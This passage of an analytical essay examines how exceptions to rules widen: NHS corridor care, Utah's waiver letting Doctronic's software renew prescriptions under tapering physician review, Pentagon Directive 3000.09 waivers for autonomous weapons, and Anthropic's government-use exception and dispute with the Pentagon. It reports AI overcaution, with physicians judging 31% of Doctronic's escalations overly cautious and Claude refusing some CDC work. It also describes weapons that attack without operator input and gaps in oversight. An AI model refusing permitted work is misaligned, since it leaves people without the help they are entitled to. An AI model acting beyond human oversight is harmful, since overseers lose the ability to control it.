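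Comparisons with 2025 can easily mislead. Researchers found that 17.7% of patients in 165 emergency departments were in temporary spaces in March 2025, nearly six times the official rate for May 2026. Both figures could be right, because the researchers took snapshots, which overrepresent patients who stay a long time. Suppose that 97 of every 100 patients stay for four hours, while the three who end up in a corridor stay for 24. The corridor patients then account for 72 of 460 patient-hours, so a snapshot would find about 16% of patients in corridors even though only 3% of arrivals were ever there.

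The Health Service Journal (2025) obtained a different total, about one million emergency patients in a year, from the responses of 66 of England's 118 acute hospital trusts. That averages roughly 2,700 a day, close to the national figure for October 2026. But the trusts used their own definitions, so the similarity does not show that use held steady.

Older evidence does point to long-term growth. The Royal College of Nursing cites a finding by the charity Age UK that cases lasting 12 hours or more had risen 525-fold since 2015/16. The multiple is so large partly because these cases were once rare, when the practice was still an exception. It had become routine by the time anyone began counting it nationally.

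Investigators from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) visited hospitals in the second half of 2025. *Patient care in temporary care environments*, their report, describes a system that uses temporary care spaces all year and has missed its four-hour target for emergency care every month since July 2015. Few incident reports recorded the space itself as a factor in harm, but HSSIB was not reassured, because hospitals gathered data so inconsistently that the effect on safety could be poorly understood.

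HSSIB also found that some hospitals had fitted plug sockets and call bells in their corridors, while others held back from safety measures for fear of making corridor care look normal. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine had voiced the same fear about the 2024 guidance, calling it "nonsensical" and saying it was "normalising the dangerous", according to ITV's *‘Dangerous’ to suggest corridor care can be delivered safely* (2024). HSSIB has the stronger argument for patients already in a corridor, who need a way to call for help. But the College has a point, because a corridor with sockets and bells is easier to use again.

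The government wants 40 hospital trusts to have no corridor care in their emergency departments by March 2027, and hopes to eradicate it everywhere by December 2028. It has published a league table and will make corridor care a key measure of hospital performance from April. This gives hospitals a reason to reduce the practice, but also to relabel it. NHS England's definition of corridor care excludes clinical spaces that a hospital opens as part of its winter planning. A trust could therefore improve its figures by planning for its overflow, whether or not this makes patients safer. An auditor should check whether the number of patients in these planned spaces rises as the corridor count falls.

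Shortage alone does not explain the pattern either. Almost 20% of trusts reported no cases in October, while 19 trusts accounted for almost 43%. Some hospitals no doubt face much worse pressure than others, but corridor care is reversible. The Morning Star reports that Watford General Hospital has eliminated it after it had become normal there.

### AI that renews prescriptions

An exception for AI could grow faster than the use of beds in hospital corridors, and attract less notice, because software doesn't take up floor space and people walking past can't see it.

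Patients normally need a licensed clinician to renew a prescription that has run out. Utah has published the terms of an exception. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets software from the company Doctronic "authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription", and the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce the rules this would otherwise break.

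This waiver also depends on federal inaction. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

| Part | Cabinet override (Vanderbilt, 2021) | Corridor care (NHS England, 2025) | AI renewals (Utah, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
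| Trigger | An urgent case, or direct oversight by a licensed practitioner | "In extremis" | A request to renew a listed drug |
| Who may invoke it | Staff at the cabinet | The hospital, under its own escalation plan | Doctronic's software, at a patient's request |
| Scope | Taking a drug before the order and the pharmacist's check | Unplanned spaces, with at least ten patient types excluded | About 190 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time |
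| Duration | One removal | "The shortest possible" | 12 months |
| Record | Volume of overrides, with no benchmark | Monthly counts for each trust since May 2026 | Monthly report from the company to the state |

The Utah trigger requires neither an emergency nor an absent doctor. Doctronic's proposal cites a shortage of primary care physicians in all but five of the state's counties, but a patient need not live in a shortage area or have tried to reach a doctor. This wording has the advantage that nobody can widen the clause by stretching the meaning of "unavailable", since the word isn't in it. Use has to be limited through scope and review instead.

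The software may not write new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle calls the drug list "very conservative" and notes that it excludes all injectables. But it includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and mistakes with these drugs can be serious. Pavelle hopes to add more drugs later. The director of the state's AI office can approve changes to the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the exception could widen without a legislative vote.

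Physicians review Doctronic's renewals less closely as the number of patients grows. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often its physicians agree with the software, but the benchmarks in its agreement have no numbers. On its face, then, the safeguard weakens after a set number of patients, however well the software has performed.

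Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, is stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before review drops to a monthly sample. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of passing it, but would be very unlikely to pass the second. The software must also hand a patient to a human if it detects conditions such as suicidality or pregnancy.

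Doctronic's early results fall below Legion's 98% standard, though the companies may not measure agreement in the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended in its first five months. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. The remaining 9% in the first figure are not all errors, because they include cases where the physician wanted more information. The sample was also small.

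The software declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This may be good for patients, but it would also widen the exception without changing the agreement, so the state would miss it by checking only the terms. The change should show up in the monthly reports, which must give the numbers of requests the software accepts and denies.

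Doctronic does most of the counting, and its own physicians have reviewed the cases, although the state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. If the software makes a serious error in 0.5% of cases and reviewers always spot it, a review of 1,000 cases would almost certainly find at least one error, while a review of 100 would find none 61% of the time. The state may have approved the change, and an auditor should ask to see the approval.

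In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for immediate suspension of the arrangement. It complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defense of the first phase, but the board's concern applies mainly to later phases.

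The pilot continued, and News From The States reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a physician checked each renewal before it went out, so that record is little evidence of how the software would perform alone. Outside testers had also found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the software.

### Harm from waiting

An auditor who looks only at how much an exception has grown will overlook the harm the base rule causes. In Sylhet Mirror's *Corridor care ‘endemic’ in UK, doctors say*, Ian Higginson says emergency doctors estimate that one extra death occurs for every 72 patients who wait between eight and 12 hours before admission. This estimate supports whatever gets people assessed and treated sooner, but it does not make corridors safe, since the patients in them are usually waiting too.

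Hospitals sometimes care for patients in corridors. HSSIB cites guidance from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine on moving patients to a ward before a bed is free. The college reasons that such a patient most likely poses a lower risk than a growing crowd of unassessed people in the emergency department. If the department cannot take anyone in, ambulances queue outside and cannot reach the next person having a stroke or heart attack. A hospital that banned corridor care without finding more beds would shift some of the risk to people at home, and its own records would not show it.

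Doctronic makes a similar argument about medicines. Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they do not take their medicine as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. The company has an obvious interest in a high estimate, and Pavelle's examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal would not fix. Still, someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and cannot get an appointment is at risk, partly because of the base rule.

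The fair comparison is therefore with the care patients would actually get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took this approach in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) when it considered whether Doctronic's software should need access to a patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the information US clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription, which is often incomplete.

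The trial is less well designed for that comparison. Doctronic will measure patient satisfaction and the time from request to pharmacy, and promises an annual review of clinical outcomes. But none of its listed benchmarks counts the doses patients missed before or after using the service, so they cannot show whether the software solves the problem that justified the waiver.

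## Checking military clauses on urgent need and lost contact

Armed forces, like hospitals, write exceptions for emergencies and for absent staff. The emergency clause covers an urgent need for a weapon, and the absent-staff clause covers an operator whose radio link to the weapon has failed. England now publishes monthly counts of corridor care, but armed forces say very little about how often they use their exceptions, so outsiders have to rely more on the wording.

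The most useful text is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Both versions are public, so anyone can compare their wording.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Under the base rule, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"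 over the use of force, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

This rule requires approval but doesn't ban anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

Four exemptions let weapons skip the senior review. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as some homing missiles, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Two more cover defensive weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. The last covers non-lethal measures against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary testing and buying process.

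Separately, the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, may waive the senior review in cases of urgent need.

### The waiver for urgent need

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the same basic structure, but several of its exceptions were narrower.

| Part | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a waiver | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
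| Who may ask for it | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries (policy, acquisition, research) or the vice chairman |
| Who grants it | The deputy secretary of defense | The deputy secretary of defense |
| What it lifts | The senior review, except the legal review | The senior review, with no stated exception |
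| Duration and record | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exemption for defense | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and platforms | The same, plus networked defense and the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No equivalent sentence |

Neither text defines what counts as an urgent need. The word "operational" suggested a need that arises from actual operations, such as troops under attack from a new kind of drone. Without that word, the clause could more easily cover a need to keep up with a rival's weapons program. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. It is unknown whether anyone in the Pentagon reads the clause this way.

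In the list of officials who may request a waiver, "and" became "or" in 2023. The 2012 wording leaves it unclear whether the three officials had to ask together. If they did, and each independently had a 30% chance of wanting a waiver for a given weapon, all three would agree 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Under the 2023 wording, any one of four officials can ask, and at least one would want a waiver 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The true gap would be smaller because officials talk to each other and share a boss. The increase from three officials to four also has an innocent explanation, because the department had split its old acquisition and technology post in two.

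Still, the officials who may ask for a waiver are the same people who conduct the review. An official who expects a colleague to refuse approval can now ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The main restraint is that the deputy secretary has to agree.

### Whether a waiver can remove the legal review

The 2012 waiver paragraph explicitly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 paragraph lacks this limit. It lets the deputy secretary waive "the requirements in this section", which include both the preliminary and final legal reviews. Someone who read only the 2023 waiver paragraph could conclude that a weapon might be used in war without any legal review.

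That conclusion would be wrong, because a separate paragraph of the 2023 text requires the heads of the military services and certain other commands and agencies to ensure legal reviews when they acquire or modify these weapons. The waiver does not cover that paragraph, which also rests on other directives, including the one on the law of war. The wording is also slightly firmer than in the 2012 version, which said legal reviews "should ensure" consistency with domestic and international law. The 2023 text says they "must address" it.

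A waiver removes the duty of three senior officials to verify that the legal review has taken place. The review itself is still required, and so is testing the weapon, but the senior officials no longer ask to see the test results. The difference is real but much smaller than the missing words suggest. Anyone auditing a waiver should list every duty in the policy and mark which ones the waiver lifts.

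One change in this paragraph looks like a simple correction. The 2012 waiver covered only the senior approval requirement in an annex. The main policy contained the same requirement, so on a strict reading approval was still needed. The 2023 waiver covers the requirement in both the annex and the main policy.

### Defending ships, bases and drones

The exemption for local defense exists because some attacks leave no time for a person to choose each target. Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 directive as deputy secretary, has cited the Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx defense system as proof that the military has used autonomous functions "for decades" (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

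In 2012 the exemption covered the static defense of crewed installations and the onboard defense of crewed platforms. An operator had to supervise the weapon, the weapon could not select people as targets, and the attack had to be "time-critical" or large enough to saturate the defenses. The 2023 text allows networked defense, so the weapon no longer has to be at the base or aboard the ship it protects. This makes military sense because a distant launcher may have a better shot.

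The 2023 text also added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment. It omits the words about time-critical and saturation attacks, so a supervised weapon could protect an uncrewed boat from a single slow vessel. The target must be "materiel", meaning equipment, but a vessel may well have people aboard.

There is a reasonable case for the new exemption, since an uncrewed boat may be protecting a crewed ship, and an enemy who can destroy such boats freely will do so. But the original exemption accepted less scrutiny to save lives when seconds counted, and the new one may apply when no lives are at risk and there is plenty of time.

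The exemption will also grow without further amendment as the military buys more drones, because each additional uncrewed vehicle is another that an exempt weapon may defend. In 2023 Hicks launched the Replicator initiative to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027.

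### When the radio link fails

The 2012 directive covered lost contact in one sentence. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version does not include that sentence.

The definition of "semi-autonomous" has mostly the same effect as the lost-contact sentence. In both versions, a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A drone designed to look for new targets whenever it loses contact is therefore autonomous and needs the senior review. The result in 2012 was similar. A weapon that failed the lost-contact test fell outside the exemption and needed senior approval, so the sentence did not ban such weapons outright.

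The two versions differ in how they treat accidents. The 2012 sentence gave engineers a rule about what the weapon must not do when the link failed. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a drone that picks a new target through a software fault can still count as semi-autonomous. Other parts of the 2023 text partly fill this gap. They list degraded communications as a cause of failure and require designs that minimize failures. They also require a weapon to stop or get more input from an operator if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area. The area limit is new, as the 2012 text mentioned only time.

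But an engineer now has to assemble the rule from several passages. The old sentence also made one test obvious, which was to cut the link and see what the weapon did. Restoring that sentence would take very little effort.

In 2023, the Department of Defense tightened another part of the definition by specifying what "specific target group" means. The term covers groups such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class or a particular model of tank. A drone that loses contact and searches for any tank of a certain model is therefore not semi-autonomous.

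Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

An exception for lost contact should be much easier to defend for the last seconds of a drone's attack than for its whole flight, because the target has less time to move. If the operator loses contact only for the last ten seconds of the dive, a tank moving at 30 kilometers per hour can travel 83 meters, so it could be anywhere in an area of about two hectares. After 20 minutes, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers, an area of about 314 square kilometers. The delay is 120 times longer, but the area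 is 14,400 times larger and could contain many other vehicles, including ambulances.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Weapons that can keep operating without a data link are already in use. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, could pursue a selected target after the link failed. Operators flew it for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, which puts it well within the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

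In June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia in an operation called Spiderweb. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone could also adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and prioritize targets with its onboard vision, and detonate on impact. The US directive does not bind Ukraine, but its definition of semi-autonomous is useful for comparison. Prioritizing targets that a person has already selected meets that definition, while choosing an aircraft outside the selected group would not.

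Russia's V2U drone appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, including where jamming blocks radio control.

In a war with heavy jamming, the enemy largely decides how often an exception for lost contact applies. Suppose an army makes 1,000 drone attacks a month and allows a drone to finish an attack alone only if its link fails. If links fail in 5% of attacks, the exception applies 50 times a month. If the enemy installs better jammers and links fail in 60%, it applies 600 times, although nobody has changed the rule or read it more loosely. Unlike the hospital that leaves an on-call post empty, the army has little control over the condition that triggers its exception.

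An army does control some of the conditions, though. It can order radio silence to keep the enemy from locating the operator, or buy cheaper radios that fail sooner. A reviewer should separate links that the enemy broke from links that the army cut or never provided.

There are good arguments for letting drones continue after they lose contact. A drone that stops then is nearly useless against a competent enemy, and one that crashes with a live warhead may hit someone. The Congressional Research Service also cites a US government paper's argument that automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives with less risk to civilians. Whether a particular weapon does so depends on how well it recognizes its target, which testing would have to establish.

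It can also be hard to tell afterward whether a person chose the target. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked without a data link to its operator, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that it was fully autonomous. There is no good way to settle this kind of dispute without a log of who selected the target and when.

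### How much selecting an operator has to do

The definition of "semi-autonomous" could widen even with a perfect radio link. It allows software to find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones selected, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision, but it sets no minimum for how much thought the operator must give.

In the war with Iran, AI reportedly helped US forces orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. One officer approving all of them would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many people share this work, so the real time per target was presumably longer. But if software doubles the number of proposed targets and the staff stays the same, the time for each one halves, even though every strike would still count as selected by a human.

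Software that only recommends targets may also fall outside the directive, and so need no waiver, because the 2023 text applies only to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could also bring a great deal of ordinary office software under weapons rules.

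### Clarification or loophole

Officials presented the 2023 text as an update of a sound policy. In its announcement, reprinted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department said that the "core of the directive remains unchanged" and attributed the changes to new technology, a new security environment and the department's new structure. Another copy of the announcement, from DoD ManTech, describes the senior review as an addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon receives. Michael Horowitz, the former official the Pentagon tasked with the update, told NOTUS that the text was meant to adapt to new technologies.

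Critics object that important terms remain open to interpretation. Just Security argues that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. One example it gives is the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate in groups. Anduril has marketed them as needing only a supervising operator, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must approve each attack. Changing an instruction or a software setting could be enough to turn such a weapon from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operation.

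The 2023 text partly addresses this objection. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the senior review only if the weapon has no mode intended for autonomous operation. It also requires a new review after a substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon's software, targets or environment. Both rules improve on the 2012 text, which already required commanders to get approval before modifying a weapon to operate outside the exemptions. But the rules still depend on stated intentions, and the department that wants the weapon writes those statements.

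"Clarification" fairly describes the legal review and most of the change on lost contact, but it doesn't describe the defensive exemptions well. Even if every added case is sensible, the amendment widened these exemptions to cover weapons that needed senior approval under the 2012 text.

Public statements can also make the rule sound stricter than it is. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires appropriate human judgment, but it also includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. People who rely on the official's statement would not know there is an exception to watch.

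### Strikes that count as self-defense

The New York Times reported in 2021 that a secret US strike cell in Syria had often classed its air strikes as self-defense, which let it avoid slower checks meant to protect civilians. People rather than autonomous weapons chose the targets, but the unit that wanted to strike also decided whether the strike counted as self-defense. An "urgent need" clause has the same weakness if the people who want the weapon also judge the urgency.

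A high share of self-defense strikes would not by itself prove misuse. Suppose a unit labels 30 of 100 strikes self-defense in the spring and 60 of 100 in the fall. If attacks on its own side also doubled, the label may have been accurate throughout. If they did not, someone outside the unit should review a random sample of the strikes to determine who was under threat at that moment, from what, and whether there was time for the ordinary checks. The reviewers would need the video and radio records, because the people who requested the strike write the justification.

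The defensive exemptions in Directive 3000.09 raise the same question. A weapon that protects a drone patrolling near an enemy harbor is being used defensively, but the patrol may be part of an attack.

### What the public knows about use

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop. The obvious reading is that every weapon until then was either not autonomous or exempt. The statement would also be literally true if the deputy secretary had waived the review for a weapon, but that reading is strained.

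If the obvious reading is right, the waiver was not needed in those years because the exemptions covered every case. The first place to look for widening would then be the decisions to class weapons as semi-autonomous or defensive.

Officials have said much less since 2023. That August, a senior defense expert told DefenseScoop that the department had started using the new review process but that the details were classified. A spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Neither source identifies a waiver that the deputy secretary has granted. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the department says so little about the process.

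### Telling Congress within 30 days

The 2023 directive does not require a record of waivers, but Congress has since added one. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. The same rule applies to waivers under any directive that replaces this one.

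This is a clear improvement, but a drafter should notice its limits before copying it. The notice comes after the waiver, and a short campaign could be over within 30 days. The notice goes to committees and must be unclassified, but the secretary may put details in a classified annex, and nobody has to publish the rest. Section 1061 also does not end a waiver when its expected duration passes, or clearly require a second notice, so a department could expect a waiver to last six months and keep it for three years.

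Counting the notices would also reveal little about how much the military relies on waivers. In a hypothetical year, four autonomous weapons need the senior review. Three receive it, and the military buys 50 of each. The fourth gets a waiver, and the military buys 10,000 because it is a cheap drone. The waiver covers 25% of the weapon types but 98.5% of the individual weapons.

Other laws require some reporting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The secretary must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 added legal reviews to those annual reports.

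None of these duties clearly covers the decision that a weapon is exempt, but the 2023 directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to ensure that program offices document each such decision, once before formal development and again before fielding. An inspector could use those documents to count how many weapons use each exemption and see whether the reasons have weakened over time. Congress could ask for the totals without learning anything secret about a particular weapon.

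### The overdue rewrite and the unfinished bill

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. It also orders a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

Three months after the deadline, the department does not appear to have published a replacement. It may be late, or it may have finished a text without releasing it. Anyone quoting the rule should first check the department's public directives website and keep a dated copy, because officials can change a word or two of an exception at each annual review.

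Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the deadline was too short for proper analysis. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. He also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded systems, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident. Horowitz was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write into law the role of humans in decisions about force.

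Congress has started to do that in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would turn the senior review into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and termination, include fail-safe mechanisms, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place. These reports could show whether weapons that skipped the senior review fail more often, if each one includes how the weapon was approved.

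The committee would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds. A legal duty to test offers less protection if few people remain to do the testing.

The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. It tells the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. Liang connects the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's military AI policy, including the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

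The bill has had a difficult year for reasons that have little to do with autonomous weapons. The House passed it 216–212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it over the war in Iran. The Senate version failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. By September 18 the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text. In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

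If the senior review becomes law, the waiver is the first thing to check in the final text. A deputy secretary can waive a requirement that exists only in the department's own directive, but waiving one that Congress has enacted generally requires permission from Congress. Lawmakers will therefore have to define "urgent" or leave it undefined for a third time.

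## Checking AI companies' clauses on governments, vetted users and agents

Armed forces get much of their AI from private companies, which set their own rules for how customers may use it. A company can change these rules without a vote, and it often puts exceptions to them in contracts that outsiders never see.

### Special terms for governments

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its AI model Claude to design weapons, track people without their consent or manage a battlefield, among other things. An exception lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to mitigate the potential harms.

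Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) contained the same clause word for word, so comparing the two public policies would not show that the clause now covers more. The first government exceptions, which Anthropic announced in June 2024, let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations still applied. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

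The clause is loose in all five parts. Its trigger is Anthropic's own judgment, and Anthropic chooses which customers get the exception. The policy sets no outer limit on scope, states no duration and requires no public record. The contracts may fill some of these gaps, but they are hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept got by suing the government. They cover deals the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

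Only the Pentagon could work out how often it relies on its exception. The district court found that the limits in the military terms are purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

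In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The negotiators also discussed an exception to the two remaining limits. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request a waiver, which Anthropic would have the authority to grant. Michael described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

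A phone call is a poor way to handle an urgent military waiver. The operation may be too secret to discuss, and whoever answers may know nothing about the target. But someone outside the Pentagon would have learned from each call that the military wanted to cross one of the limits. Narrow conditions agreed in advance, with an outsider with security clearance reviewing each use afterward, could have kept that benefit without making a commander wait for a company to respond.

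Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's wording, and the company refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

### The arguments on each side

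The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, unlike a software supplier, are accountable for how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to attach conditions to critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

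In 2025, Claude refused some work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael was more troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

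Anthropic based its argument largely on what Claude could do. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

These positions are compatible, because a buyer may reasonably reject a tool that comes with conditions and a seller may reasonably refuse to supply one for a job it would do badly. That disagreement alone would have ended with a canceled contract. The lawsuits are about the penalties the government added.

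### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation did not meet the terms of the procurement law Hegseth had cited. The evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

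On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled differently on a separate designation under a 2018 law, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. It held, two to one, that a supplier can pose such a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

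Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on a narrow limit could lose far more than one contract, so other suppliers will have less reason to insist on one.

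On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the Pentagon's business soon, because in September the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

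### What OpenAI and Google accepted

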